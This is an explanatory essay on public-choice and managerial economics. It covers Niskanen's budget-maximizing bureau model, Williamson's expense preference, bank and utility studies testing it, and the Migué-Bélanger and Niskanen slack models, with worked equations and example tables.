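# Discretionary slack and bureau-shaping as alternatives to the budget-maximizing bureaucrat

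## What does it mean to say that bureaucrats maximize their budgets?

The budget-maximizing model is the economic theory that the head of a government agency seeks the largest total budget the agency's funders will grant, and that agencies therefore grow too large. William Niskanen, an American economist and former defense analyst, first published the model in *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy* (1968) and developed it in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). It belongs to public choice, the school of economics that treats voters, politicians and officials as people with interests of their own. Weimer, a political scientist who studied under Niskanen, recalled in an obituary that most economists of the time instead assumed that governments and their officers stepped in selflessly wherever markets failed.

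The model had practical consequences. In *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, a critique of the model, Miller and Moe (1983) described it as the cornerstone of a movement to hand public services to private firms and make suppliers compete. Niskanen later credited the literature around his book with inspiring privatization in American states and cities and in Margaret Thatcher's Britain.

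### Bureaus and their sponsors

Niskanen's *A Reassessment* (1996) defines a bureau as an organization with two features. Its owners and employees may not keep the difference between its revenue and its costs as personal income, and at least part of its revenue comes from something other than selling its output by the unit, usually a regular appropriation or grant. A defense department fits this definition completely, and a public hospital that charges some of its patients fits it in part, as do most private charities. Niskanen uses "bureaucrat" to mean the senior official who runs the bureau, and intends no insult by it. The sponsor is whoever sets the budget, which for a government bureau is generally a legislature or one of its committees.

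Economists before Niskanen mostly wrote about government as a single household that bought things on behalf of its citizens. *The Structure of the Budgetary Process*, a set of lecture notes from 2013, explains that Niskanen instead treated bureaus as sellers, politicians as buyers, and the yearly budget round as a market between them, in which agencies court clients and advertise their services much as firms do.

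However, this market has only one seller and one buyer, which economists call a bilateral monopoly. The army can sell national defense only to the government, and the government has no other army to buy from. The bureau also promises a whole year's output in return for a whole year's budget from the sponsor, instead of charging a price per unit.

The lump sum matters because it can let a bureau obtain more money than it would by selling the same output at a price per unit. Suppose a shopper values a first loaf of bread at $5, a second at $3 and a third at $2. At $2 a loaf, she buys three for $6 and gets $4 more in value than she paid, which economists call consumer surplus. A baker who could instead offer her three loaves for $10 or no bread at all would take that surplus for himself. Niskanen credited the economist Gordon Tullock with the insight that a bureau can do the same by offering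 a total output for a total budget, all or nothing, and so extract everything the service is worth to the sponsor.

### Why the budget, and why the sponsor cannot check the cost

In his 1968 article, Niskanen used the budget as a proxy for what an official might care about, without claiming that officials love large budgets for their own sake. His list included salary, perquisites, public reputation, power, patronage, and the ease of managing and changing the bureau. He contended that all of these rise with the total budget. A growing bureau, for example, has more posts to promote people into. He thought the assumption would work even for officials who cared little about money and a good deal about the public interest, since reforms also need funds. He remarked that the most distinguished public servants of recent years had greatly enlarged their bureaus' budgets, but this observation covers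 only a few prominent careers, and he offered no systematic evidence for it in the article.

The other half of the argument is that, in the model, only the bureau's head is in a position to know the minimum cost of an output, meaning the least that anyone could produce it for. The sponsor has no rival supplier whose prices it could compare, and the bureau's head has no reason to volunteer the figure, or even to find it out. Past budgets are a poor guide because they may reflect what the sponsor was willing to pay rather than what the work had to cost. An outside analyst would have to work out the minimum cost from the details of production and the prices of labor and equipment.

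A junior official could tell the sponsor the truth in the hope of promotion. Niskanen (1975), in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, thought this was rare, because the head of a bureau can spread comforts among well-placed subordinates until each has more to lose than to gain by talking. Legislators have weak reasons to investigate, because the savings from a leaner bureau go to all voters, while the work falls on the few legislators who look into it.

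### The model in numbers

Niskanen's 1975 article and Miller and Moe's both write the model in the same simple form. Let Q be the bureau's output. The most that the sponsor would pay for that output is

B = aQ − bQ²

where a is roughly the value of the first unit and b governs how quickly further units lose value. The minimum cost of producing the output is

C = cQ + dQ²

where c is roughly the cost of the first unit and d governs how quickly further units become dearer.

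The efficient output is the one that makes the gap between value and cost as wide as possible. That gap is B − C = (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q². It stops growing where one more unit adds as much to cost as to value, that is, where a − 2bQ = c + 2dQ. Solving for Q gives

Q = (a − c) / (2(b + d)).

A budget-maximizing official solves a different problem. He wants B as large as possible and faces one constraint: the budget must cover the cost of the output he has promised, or he will fail to deliver it. As long as B is still rising, he pushes output up until the budget only just covers the cost. Setting aQ − bQ² equal to cQ + dQ² and dividing by Q gives

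Q = (a − c) / (b + d),

exactly twice the efficient output. The doubling follows from the shape of the curves. The gap between value and cost starts at zero, peaks at the efficient output and falls back to zero at double that output, which is where the official stops.

Consider an example bureau with a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1.

| Output | Most the sponsor would pay | Minimum cost | Difference |
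|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 900 | 300 | 600 |
| 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| 30 | 2,100 | 1,500 | 600 |
| 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 3,500 | −1,000 |

The efficient output is 20 units, which are worth 1,600 to the sponsor and cost 800 to produce. The budget-maximizer produces 40, where budget and cost are both 2,400. He would prefer the 2,500 budget that goes with 50 units, but he could not produce them for that amount. The bureau spends every dollar on output and produces it at the lowest possible cost, so the loss comes entirely from producing too much. The last unit is worth about 20 to the sponsor and costs about 100 to make. Units that cost more than they are worth use up the 800 of net value that the sponsor could have had at 20 units.

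A sponsor that knew the true costs would ask for 20 units. To win approval for more, the official has to make every smaller package look like a bad bargain. Friedman explains in *Why Bureaucrats don't Maximize their Budgets* that the bureau does this by exaggerating the cost of any lower output until the claimed cost exceeds what that output is worth. Here the official might claim that 20 units would cost 1,700.

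Niskanen's 1968 article used different numbers and compared the bureau with a competitive industry. Given the same demand and costs, a private monopoly produced 50 units, a competitive industry 100 and a bureau about 167. Niskanen claimed that a bureau's output is "up to twice" that of a competitive industry. This is looser than the exact doubling above because a competitive industry whose purchases drive up the price of its inputs already produces more than the output that maximizes B − C. In the same example, the bureau's heavy buying raised its suppliers' earnings to nearly three times what they would have been under competition, and Niskanen expected those suppliers to lobby for the bureau's survival.

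In a second case, the budget peaks while it still exceeds the cost of the work. Suppose that better methods cut d in the example from 1 to 0.25. The official could now afford 64 units, but the sponsor would pay slightly less for 64 than for 50. He stops at 50, collects 2,500 and needs only 1,625 to do the work. Niskanen called the remaining 875 "fat", and wrote that the official's only concern about costs here is that they use up the whole budget. An official whose costs limit his budget should look for savings, because each saving lets him promise more output and ask for more money. Once the budget has peaked, savings are of no use to him. Niskanen thought this difference explained why bureaus seem both to cut costs and to waste large sums.

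### How much depends on a passive sponsor

Niskanen recognized that he was describing a bilateral monopoly, but he did not model it as one. As Miller and Moe point out, his legislature reveals the most it would pay for each level of output and then lets the official choose, which is strange behavior for a buyer. Niskanen argued in defense that legislatures work through committees, which attract members with unusually strong demand for the service in question. The textbook chapter *Inefficiency of Bureaucracy* (2003) gives the example of the agriculture committee in the US House of Representatives, whose members tend to come from farming districts. Such a committee can put a single large proposal to the full legislature, which will accept anything it slightly prefers to nothing. Miller and Moe replied that studies of budgeting had found appropriations committees to be rather frugal.

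They then kept the budget-maximizing official and changed only the bargaining. In their version a committee buys output at a price per unit. If the committee first announces how much it would buy at each price, the official names the price that brings in the most money. For the example bureau, their formulas give a price of 50, an output of 25 and a budget of 1,250. If the committee hides its demand and makes the official say first how much he would supply at each price, he does best by reporting his true average costs, because at any given price he gets the largest budget by promising as much output as the money will cover. The committee then buys 20 units for 800, which is the efficient output at minimum cost, even though the official has exactly the motive that Niskanen described.

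Both arrangements are extremes, and Miller and Moe concede that the conditions for the second are unrealistic. But their analysis shows that bureaucrats' desire for large budgets produces oversized bureaus only if the sponsor also gives up its bargaining power. Conybeare's *Bureaucracy, Monopoly, and Competition* similarly argued that the oversupply result holds only where the bureau can charge its sponsor the full value of every unit. Casas-Pardo and Puchades-Navarro's *A Critical Comment on Niskanen's Model* (2001) went further, arguing that a genuine bilateral monopoly never leads to oversupply. By 1996 Niskanen had accepted that sponsors are not passive, though he believed that committees use their power mainly to benefit their own members and seldom to make bureaus cheaper.

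### The trouble with the motive

The assumption about what officials want also had problems. In the ordinary case, where the example bureau produces 40 units, the model predicts that the bureau will produce too much, but without waste. The economist Earl Thompson objected to this in a 1973 review, and Niskanen came to agree because his own experience of government suggested that waste was common rather than a special case. Weimer remembered Niskanen worrying about the problem in evening seminars with his students.

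Friedman illustrates the difficulty with two officials. Abe has a budget of $10 million but must spend $9.9 million of it on paper for tax forms, which leaves $100,000 for himself, his secretary and his office rent. Bernie has $1 million and no duties. Most people would rather be Bernie. A defender of Niskanen could reply that the example leaves out the pay, rank and reputation that may come with running a $10 million operation. This reply depends on a link between budgets and rewards, and Niskanen himself became less confident in that link. In 1975 he still thought there was good evidence for it, citing work on public schools. By 1996 he reported that later research had found officials' salaries only weakly related to the size and growth of their budgets.

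Officials cannot keep the money in their budgets. The economists Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger argued in 1974 that officials want a larger budget for its slack, the part left over after covering the minimum cost, because they can spend it as they like. The British political scientist Patrick Dunleavy argued that senior officials often do not want a larger budget and would rather reshape their agency around the kind of work they enjoy.

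## Do managers of firms spend profit on staff and perks?

The theory that officials want slack grew out of research on private companies. In 1932 Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means asked whether one could assume that the people who control a modern corporation would run it in its shareholders' interests. The economist Oliver Williamson built a model around this question in a 1963 article and his 1964 dissertation. He later explained in *Microanalytic Business History* that he had assumed managers often controlled their firms in practice and pursued their own satisfaction, with profit as only one part of it. The behavior he described is called expense preference, a manager's taste for spending more on staff, perks and offices than would maximize profit.

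### Williamson's model

Managers in the model gain from staff, emoluments and discretionary profit. A large staff brings a manager status and power, much as a large budget does for Niskanen's bureaucrat. Emoluments are perks, such as a company car or a lavish office, beyond what the firm would have to pay to keep the manager. Discretionary profit is what remains after the firm has paid its taxes and given its owners the minimum profit that keeps them from intervening. Managers can invest this money in projects they like. INFLIBNET's *Organizational Goals-III*, a university course text, adds that such investment excludes spending the firm needs to survive, such as regularly replacing its equipment.

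Let R be the firm's revenue, C its production costs, S its spending on staff and M its spending on emoluments. Let t be the tax rate on profit and π₀ the minimum profit, after tax, that the owners will accept. Discretionary profit is then

D = (1 − t)(R − C − S − M) − π₀

The managers choose S, M and the firm's output to get the mix of S, M and D they like best, but D may not fall below zero.

Staff in this model are partly useful, because salespeople and administrators help to bring in revenue. A manager who cared only about profit would keep adding staff until the last dollar spent on them brought in exactly one dollar. Williamson's managers go further. Suppose they value a dollar of staff spending as much as v dollars of discretionary profit. If the last dollar spent on staff brings in only r dollars, the firm loses 1 − r dollars before tax, and the managers lose (1 − t)(1 − r) dollars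 of discretionary profit. They stop hiring when this loss equals v, which means that

r = 1 − v / (1 − t).

The last dollar of staff spending therefore brings in less than a dollar whenever managers like having staff.

In an example firm, with all amounts in millions of dollars, spending S on staff brings in 3S − 0.025S² after production costs, so profit before tax is 2S − 0.025S². The owners require an after-tax profit of 10. The managers receive no emoluments and value each dollar of staff spending as much as 50 cents of discretionary profit, so their score in the table below is discretionary profit plus half of staff spending.

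| Staff spending | Profit before tax | Managers' score, no tax | Managers' score, 50% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 23.75 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 30 |
| 50 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 33.75 |
| 60 | 30 | 50 | 35 |
| 70 | 17.5 | 42.5 | Owners get less than 10 |

Profit peaks when the firm spends 40 on staff. Without a tax, the managers spend 50 and give up 2.5 of profit. With a 50 percent tax, they spend 60, because each dollar of profit they give up costs them only 50 cents after tax. A profit-maximizing firm would spend 40 with or without the tax, because halving profit at every level of staff spending doesn't change which level is most profitable.

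The tax effect has a limit. At a tax rate of 70 percent, the managers would like to spend about 73, but this would leave the owners with less than 10. The most they can spend while satisfying the owners is about 56, which is less than they spent under the lower tax.

Suppose demand rises and each dollar of staff spending brings in an extra 50 cents. A profit-maximizing firm would raise its staff spending from 40 to 50, and Williamson's managers would raise theirs from 50 to 60. Both kinds of firm hire during a boom, so such hiring is not evidence of expense preference.

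Firms whose managers value staff and perks differ more from profit-maximizing firms if the managers care less about another dollar of discretionary profit when they already have plenty. In a boom, these managers then spend more of their gains on staff and perks, and in a slump they make deeper cuts than a profit-maximizing firm would. A fixed yearly tax, unrelated to profit, would not change a profit-maximizer's hiring but would make these managers trim their staff. The effect of the profit tax rate also becomes harder to predict, because a higher rate makes staff cheaper relative to profit but leaves the managers with less to spend. Williamson (1972) worked out these responses in *Managerial Discretion Models* for general utility functions, which describe mathematically what someone values.

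Some economists rejected this approach. *Regulation as a System of Incentives* (Czamanski, Henderson and colleagues, 1980), a review of utility regulation for the US Department of Energy, reported the complaint that a single utility function for a whole firm treats shareholders and managers as if they had the same tastes. The objection is weaker if the function describes only the managers and the owners appear as a constraint, as in the example.

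### When managers have room to spend

Managers' taste for staff affects a firm's spending only if they can act on it. In *Regulation, deregulation and managerial behaviour*, Gropper and Oswald (1996) argue that expense preference should appear where managers do not own the firm, where monitoring them is costly, and where competition is weak or regulation limits it. In a competitive market, a firm that overspends on staff has to charge more than its rivals and loses customers.

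Financial markets can also discipline managers. Czamanski and colleagues describe how wasteful management makes a company worth less than its assets could be in other hands, which attracts takeover bids. A manager who loses several companies this way becomes less employable. A firm with poor profits also pays more to raise capital. All these checks depend on information that comes largely from the managers, who have reasons to withhold or distort it. Niskanen's sponsor has the same problem when it tries to find out the minimum cost of a bureau's work.

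Small businesses provide some direct evidence for these conditions. *A note on savings and loan ownership structure and expense preference* (Gropper and Hudson, 2003) cites Ang and colleagues (2000), who found that conflicts of interest between owners and managers cost more when an outsider ran the business. Bank monitoring reduced these costs.

Williamson came to believe that large companies had found another check on managers' discretion. The business historian Alfred Chandler described how firms such as Du Pont and General Motors replaced a single hierarchy of functional departments with semi-autonomous divisions, each responsible for its own profits. A head office compared the divisions, moved cash to the most profitable uses and left daily operations to the divisions' managers. Williamson concluded that this structure worked like a small capital market inside the company, and he began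 to play down his earlier arguments about managerial discretion. He relied on Chandler's history and his own reasoning about organization, and did not report a test showing that staff spending fell in companies that adopted the new structure.

### Evidence from banks

American banks before the 1980s met most of the conditions for expense preference. The law fixed key interest rates and restricted entry, and many towns had only one bank or a few that rarely competed. Shareholders in the larger banks did not run them.

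Edwards (1977), in *Managerial Objectives in Regulated Industries*, used these conditions to test the theory. Using combined figures for the banks in each of 44 metropolitan areas in the 1960s, he examined whether banks employed more people and spent more on wages where a few of them held most of the market. According to Gropper and Oswald, he found that wage and salary spending rose with monopoly power. Banks in the concentrated markets charged higher prices without reporting correspondingly higher profits, as one would expect if managers were spending the difference.

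Averages for whole cities can hide large differences between banks. In 1979 Timothy Hannan therefore tested the theory on 367 individual banks in Pennsylvania, using data from 1970. He measured each market's concentration by the share its three largest banks held, and again found evidence of expense preference in both employment and wages.

Banks in concentrated markets might need more staff for reasons unrelated to their managers' tastes. Hannan and Mavinga (1980), in *Expense Preference and Managerial Control*, addressed this problem by adding data on who owned each bank. An owner who runs a bank pays for unnecessary employees out of her own profit, so weak competition should not tempt her to hire them. A salaried manager has no such reason for restraint. They studied spending on wages, furniture and equipment, and premises at 366 Pennsylvania banks in 1970. In uncompetitive markets, manager-controlled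 banks spent more than owner-controlled banks on items that managers were likely to enjoy. This is better evidence than a comparison of markets alone, because a feature of the market that requires more staff should affect both kinds of bank.

In 1985, Richard Arnould found a similar pattern in top salaries. In his sample of 170 banks in Michigan and Illinois, chief operating officers earned more in salary and bonuses where ownership was dispersed and competition was weak. The higher pay could be a perk that these executives awarded themselves, but it could also reflect a harder job.

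Other studies found no evidence for the theory. In 1978 Stephen Rhoades examined salaries, fringe benefits, furniture, office supplies, advertising and premises at 524 banks, and none of them supported it. Smirlock and Marshall argued in 1983 that managers of large organizations are harder to monitor, so a study that ignores size may attribute its effects to weak competition. When they held bank size constant across 97 banks in 27 metropolitan areas, market concentration had no effect on the number of employees.

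### The intercept test

Much of this research relied on the intercept test, which checks for a constant amount of extra staff after allowing for a firm's size and the wages it pays.

1. Assume that a 1 percent increase in staff always raises revenue by the same percentage, α. Economists call a production process with this kind of constant relationship Cobb-Douglas. If the firm has revenue R and L employees, one more employee brings in αR/L.

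2. A profit-maximizing firm hires until this amount equals the wage w, so it employs L = αR/w people.

3. A manager with expense preference gets v dollars' worth of satisfaction from each dollar of wages. To him, an employee effectively costs only (1 − v)w, so he employs L = αR/((1 − v)w) people.

4. In logarithms, the manager's choice becomes

   ln L = ln α − ln(1 − v) + ln R − ln w.

The taste for staff appears only in the constant −ln(1 − v), so it raises the intercept of the line that relates staff to revenue and wages but does not change its slopes. If v is 0.2, the manager hires 25 percent more people than a profit-maximizer with the same revenue and wage.

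5. The researcher estimates this line from data on many firms and adds a variable that equals one for firms whose managers have more freedom, and zero for the rest. If that variable has a positive effect, the researcher concludes that those managers have expense preference.

Savings and loan associations, American lenders that take deposits and mostly make home loans, seemed ideal for this test. Some are stock associations, owned by shareholders who can monitor managers and press for profit, while others are mutuals, owned by depositors who have very little control over how managers run them. The theory therefore predicts a higher intercept for mutuals. In 1981 Verbrugge and Jahera studied 116 Californian associations and found that mutuals spent significantly more on personnel than otherwise similar stock associations.

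Mester (1989), in *Testing for Expense Preference Behavior*, showed that such results could mislead. She derived the exact conditions that firms' cost functions, which relate costs to input prices and output, must satisfy for the intercept test to be valid. Savings and loan data did not satisfy them, because stock and mutual associations had different cost structures and neither had Cobb-Douglas technology.

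Both failures matter for step 4. Suppose mutuals handle many small accounts and stock associations handle fewer large ones. Mutuals would then need more clerks per dollar of deposits even if their managers wanted only profit, and the test would count the extra clerks as expense preference. If the technology is not Cobb-Douglas, the relationship between staff and revenue is not the straight line assumed in the test. The estimated effect of being a mutual can then include part of the curvature, especially if mutuals and stock associations differ in size.

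Mester devised a more general test that did not need these assumptions. Her results, from data on 149 Californian associations in 1982, did not support the earlier conclusion about mutual managers. The year before, Blair and Placone had also found no effect of ownership in a sample of about 2,000 associations. However, Mester reported in 1991 that mutual managers chose an inefficient mix of outputs, which suggests a conflict with their owners even if the managers did not overstaff.

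Another problem with the intercept test is that it treats v as fixed, which means a manager values the thousandth employee as highly as the first, however much profit he has already given up. This is a linear utility function, and the managers in the example firm above have one too. If v instead changes with the firm's profit, expense preference no longer adds a constant amount to the intercept.

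Izawa and Tsutsui (1998), in *Managerial objectives in Japanese banking*, showed that most earlier tests of expense preference were valid only if the utility function was linear. Those tests also looked for expense preference only through its supposed link to market structure or ownership, so they could not detect it if all managers overspent equally. Izawa and Tsutsui developed a test without that link and applied it to Japanese banks. The data rejected the linear utility function, and the banks showed neither profit maximization nor expense preference. This suggests that some managers pursue goals that neither theory includes.

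### Tests after deregulation

Another way to test the theory is to see whether spending changes when competition does. The United States increased competition among banks in the 1980s, when it phased out limits on deposit interest rates and relaxed rules on where banks could open branches and what they could sell. If the old rules had let managers overspend, deregulation should have forced them to stop.

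Gropper and Oswald compared 1,327 small and medium-sized banks in 1979–80 with 904 in 1985–86. Holding size and product mix constant, they estimated that banks employed 2.6 to 3.2 percent fewer people after deregulation, which is about four or five people at an average bank. Personnel spending fell by roughly $53,000 to $62,000 a bank in 1982 dollars. They also found that a broader group of expenses, including travel and memberships, fell, but they found no drop in spending on furniture and equipment alone.

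These reductions are modest, and deregulation may not have caused all of them. The comparison uses a single variable to separate the earlier years from the later ones, so it also captures anything else that changed, such as new office technology. Because the data concealed each bank's identity and location, Gropper and Oswald could not run the stronger test of whether staffing fell most where competition increased most.

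Gropper and Hudson used a method based on output instead of staffing. It comes from a 1988 article by Akella and Greenbaum, who had found expense preference in 386 savings and loan associations in three states. A manager who likes having staff may expand lending and deposits past the most profitable level, even if he produces that larger output efficiently. High wages should also discourage him less than a profit-maximizer, because he gets some enjoyment from the staff he pays for.

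Gropper and Hudson applied this test to several thousand associations across the country. Assuming that associations had market power over borrowers, they estimated that the effect of local wages on lending in 1979–80 was −0.068 for stock associations and −0.040 for mutuals. The gap was 0.028 for lending and 0.050 for deposits, both in the direction expense preference predicts. By 1987–88 the lending gap had disappeared, and the deposit gap had fallen by about four-fifths. Their results were similar when they assumed that associations had market power over depositors instead.

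The fall is larger and more consistent than the one among banks, but the method still assumes that stock and mutual associations would respond to wages the same way if their managers wanted the same things. Mester's evidence that the two types have different cost structures makes this doubtful. Gropper and Hudson also acknowledged that they could not identify the exact cause of the fall from their data. Competition may have changed managers' behavior or driven the worst-run associations out of business.

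More recent methods measure efficiency directly. *Organizational Form and Expense Preference* (Hasan and Lozano 1999) compared Spanish savings banks, which are mutuals, with commercial banks, which have shareholders, from 1986 to 1995. It estimated a cost frontier, the lowest cost at which a bank could produce its output given the prices it paid for labor, premises and funds. Banks above the frontier spend more than they need to. The method separates this excess from random variation by assuming that random variation can raise or lower costs, while inefficiency can only raise them.

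Hasan and Lozano addressed Mester's criticism by estimating a separate frontier for each type of bank. On non-interest costs, savings banks had an average inefficiency score of 0.127 and commercial banks 0.041, or roughly 13 and 4 percent above the frontier. Savings banks also did worse on employee costs. They were no worse at controlling interest costs, which bring managers little personal benefit, although their access to cheap household deposits partly explains this.

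Mester's correction had removed the evidence for expense preference in California, but a similar correction strengthened it in Spain. When Hasan and Lozano used one frontier for both types of bank and controlled for size, branches and other differences, ownership had no statistically significant effect on these costs. It had a clear effect when they used separate frontiers. However, separate frontiers compare each bank only with the best banks of its own type. The savings banks' higher average inefficiency score therefore shows that they were further behind the best of their own type than commercial banks were, but does not prove that they spent more than commercial banks would have on the same work. Hasan and Lozano also accepted that inefficiency could come from incompetence or local economic conditions.

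Mutual ownership does not always lead to worse results. Gropper and Hudson cite a 1999 study by Valnek in which British building societies, mutual lenders similar to savings and loan associations, appeared to outperform banks with shareholders. The study compared overall performance, so it does not rule out some overspending on staff, but it makes the general claim that mutuals are wasteful hard to defend.

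The banking studies support a claim about competition better than one about managers' tastes. Staffing and the signs of excess output fell as markets opened, and the effect of ownership in concentrated markets fits the theory. But a manager who dislikes looking for savings would also employ too many people when competition is weak, even if he didn't enjoy having a large staff. Only Izawa and Tsutsui tested for a taste for staff separately from ownership and market structure, and they did not find one.

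### Regulated utilities

Electric and water utilities often have local monopolies, so they are another likely place to find expense preference. *Managerial Discretion and Public Utility Regulation* argues that managers in regulated industries have more opportunity for discretionary spending. A regulator usually lets a utility recover its costs and earn a limited return on its capital. If lower costs lead only to lower permitted prices, managers have little reason to cut staff.

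The same rule can cause a different kind of waste. Suppose a utility can raise capital at 8 percent and the regulator lets it earn 10 percent. Every extra $100 million of plant then raises its permitted profit by $2 million, so it may build a power station even when hiring more workers would be cheaper. This is the Averch-Johnson effect, named after the economists who described it in the early 1960s. The utility in their model aims only to maximize profit, and it uses too much capital and too little labor, whereas expense preference produces too much staff. Building too many power stations is therefore not evidence that a utility's managers like spending money on themselves.

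The economists Michael Crew and Paul Kleindorfer combined the two motives in one model, which Czamanski and colleagues set out. Its managers value both staff and profit, and the regulator caps the return on capital. As the regulator lowers the permitted return toward the actual cost of capital, each extra dollar of plant earns the firm less, but managers value an extra dollar of staff as much as before. They therefore shift spending toward staff. A regulator who looked only for excess power stations could think the policy had worked, when the waste had moved to the payroll.

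Most of the early tests on utilities dealt only with capital. Czamanski and colleagues reviewed five under a heading about expense preference, but all five were tests of whether electric utilities used too much capital. Three found that they did. Courville examined 110 power plants and found that in 105 of them the last dollar spent on capital yielded significantly less electricity than the last dollar spent on fuel. Boyes examined 60 plants and found no statistically significant effect of the regulatory limit.

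Fox also rejected the Averch-Johnson effect, but his result is more relevant to what managers want. He studied 28 electric companies in 1967 and tested whether they maximized profit under a regulatory limit, profit without one, or revenue. They appeared to maximize revenue while covering their cost of capital, which is closer to the behavior of Niskanen's bureaucrat than to that of a manager who wants slack. The sample is small, and Fox did not test for expense preference.

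Rothwell (1985), in *Comparing Models of Electric Utility Behavior*, studied the types of power plant that utilities chose between 1970 and 1977 and reached a different conclusion. Profit maximization fitted the choices better than revenue maximization, cost minimization or revenue minimization. But the choice of power plant reveals little about how many assistants managers employ, so they may still have overspent on staff.

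Research on expense preference itself is thinner. Hasan and Lozano list a 1985 article on electric utilities by Awh and Primeaux as evidence for the theory, but the article's abstract does not support that reading. Mixon and Upadhyaya (1999), in *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Attempts to Curb Expense Preference Behavior*, examined chief executives' pay at electric utilities. They argued that owners of regulated utilities had little incentive to use bonuses and stock options, the usual remedy for overspending, because the overspending cost the owners nothing. Weak pay incentives do not establish, however, that executives hired unnecessary staff. In 1996, the same economists had linked heavier regulation to more expense preference in trucking.

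The remedy also depends on whether the regulator can detect the waste. Czamanski and colleagues modeled a manager who values both profit and spending that contributes nothing to output. If the regulator can detect all the waste and refuse to pay for it, it should lower the permitted return until no excess profit remains. If it can detect none, a manager left with no excess profit has no reason to limit waste, which can grow as large as the profit of an unregulated monopoly. In that case, the regulator does better by letting the firm keep some profit, so the manager has something to lose by overspending. By the same reasoning, the head of a public bureau, who cannot pocket any surplus, has even more reason to spend it inside the bureau.

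## What changes if officials want slack instead of a bigger budget?

In *Toward a General Theory of Managerial Discretion* (1974), Jean-Luc Migué and Gérard Bélanger applied the economics of managerial discretion, which Williamson had developed for private firms, to Niskanen's model of bureaus. They kept Niskanen's assumptions that the sponsor will pay up to the full value of the service and that only the official knows the minimum cost of providing it. They dropped his assumption that the official spends as much of the budget as he can on output.

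Slack, or the discretionary budget, is a bureau's total budget minus the minimum cost of the output its sponsor expects. It resembles a firm's profit, except that nobody in the bureau may keep it as personal income. In *Maximization of Discretionary Budget*, a thesis on how US federal agencies bought computers, Blythe (1983) gives special projects and additional staff as typical uses. Niskanen later added equipment, office perks and spending that pleases the politicians who oversee the bureau. Slack can also mean an easier working day. If ten people could do a job and the bureau employs twelve, the wages of the extra two are slack, even if all twelve share the work.

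Migué and Bélanger's official values output as well as slack. His budget is always too large, because it covers slack on top of the minimum cost of his output. He usually produces too much as well, because he will give up some slack for more output. Only an official who values nothing but slack produces the efficient output, where the sponsor's valuation exceeds the minimum cost by the most.

### Thompson's objection

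This change also solved a problem that Earl Thompson had found in Niskanen's 1971 book. Niskanen's bureaus were perfectly efficient unless another unit of output was worth nothing to the sponsor.

In the example bureau, d measures how quickly the cost of each additional unit rises. When d is above 0.6, a budget-maximizer puts every saving from better methods into more output. He wastes every further saving when d is below 0.6, although his motives are the same.

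Niskanen had accepted this criticism by 1975, and in 1996 he suspected that his long experience as a defense analyst had misled him. Military officers can rise only within their own service, so they may gain more from its growth than civil servants who can move to another bureau.

He was slower to appreciate Migué and Bélanger's solution. *Public Choice* had printed his comment alongside their article, and in a footnote to his 1975 article he apologized for not recognizing in that comment how important their contribution was. He still thought their work incomplete, because they had assumed that officials value output and slack without deriving this from what officials get out of their jobs.

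### Niskanen's 1975 revision

Niskanen's own version appeared in *Bureaucrats and Politicians*, in the *Journal of Law and Economics*. It begins with an official who does not care about budgets, output or efficiency for their own sake. He cares about Y, the present value of the income he will get from his post, and P, its perks, which include leisure, comfortable surroundings and other people's respect. Without the constants, which only set the scale, his satisfaction is

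U = Y^m × P^n

where m and n measure how much he values income and perks.

Both depend on what the bureau does, through a reward structure that the sponsor sets:

Y = Q^β₁ × (B − C)^γ₁

P = Q^β₂ × (B − C)^γ₂

Each exponent gives the percentage by which a reward rises when output or slack rises by 1 percent. If β₁ is 0.8, for example, 1 percent more output raises the official's income by about 0.8 percent.

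These equations could describe a manager in any organization, but Niskanen argued that bureaus differ in having a low γ₁, which means the official's income depends little on slack. A manager in a profit-seeking firm can be paid more when the firm has more left over, but a bureau's head cannot pay himself the slack. He can turn it into income only by showing that he could do the work for less and winning promotion to a better-paid post. Niskanen thought this seldom worked, because senior government posts pay relatively little and outsiders judging him do not know the minimum cost of the work. His perks depend more on slack, because he can spend it on his office, his staff and his own free time.

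Putting the expressions for Y and P into the first equation gives

U = Q^β × (B − C)^γ

where β = mβ₁ + nβ₂ and γ = mγ₁ + nγ₂. An official's β and γ therefore depend on his tastes and on the rewards his job offers. Suppose that β₁ is 0.8, γ₁ is 0.2, β₂ is 0.2 and γ₂ is 0.8. An official for whom m and n are both 1 has a β of 1 and a γ of 1. If he valued perks twice as much, with n equal to 2, the same job would give him a β of 1.2 and a γ of 1.8, and he would lean further toward slack. Niskanen expected bureaus to attract people like this, because the rewards they offer suit people who care more about perks than about pay.

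The official now chooses the output that gives him the most satisfaction. With the same value and cost curves as before, slack is

B − C = (a − c)Q − (b + d)Q².

Beyond the efficient output, producing more reduces slack. The official keeps going until the satisfaction he gains from another 1 percent of output equals the satisfaction he loses through lower slack. This happens where

β = γ × [2(b + d)Q − (a − c)] / [(a − c) − (b + d)Q].

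The fraction on the right is the percentage of slack that he loses by raising output 1 percent. Solving for Q gives

Q = [(β + γ) / (β + 2γ)] × (a − c) / (b + d).

The term in square brackets is one half if β is zero and one if γ is zero. The efficient output is half of (a − c) / (b + d), and the 1971 budget-maximizer's output is the full amount, so every official who values both output and slack produces more than the efficient output but less than the 1971 budget-maximizer.

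### The example bureau under different motives

With a = 100, b = 1, c = 20 and d = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Official's motive | Output | Budget | Minimum cost | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack only (β = 0) | 20 | 1,600 | 800 | 800 |
| Both equally (β = γ) | 26.7 | 1,956 | 1,244 | 711 |
| Mostly output (β = 4γ) | 33.3 | 2,222 | 1,778 | 444 |
| Output only (γ = 0) | 40 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 |

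An official who wants only slack produces the efficient 20 units but spends 1,600 on work that could be done for 800, while one who wants only output produces twice as much at the lowest possible cost. If the official wants both, the bureau produces too much and spends more than it needs to. When β equals γ, the last unit is worth about 47 to the sponsor and costs at least 73 to make, and the bureau also has 711 to spend as it likes.

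Thompson's sudden switch between thrift and waste disappears. If better methods cut d from 1 to 0.25, the official with equal β and γ raises his output from 26.7 to 42.7 and his slack from 711 to 1,138, using part of the saving for more output and keeping the rest as slack.

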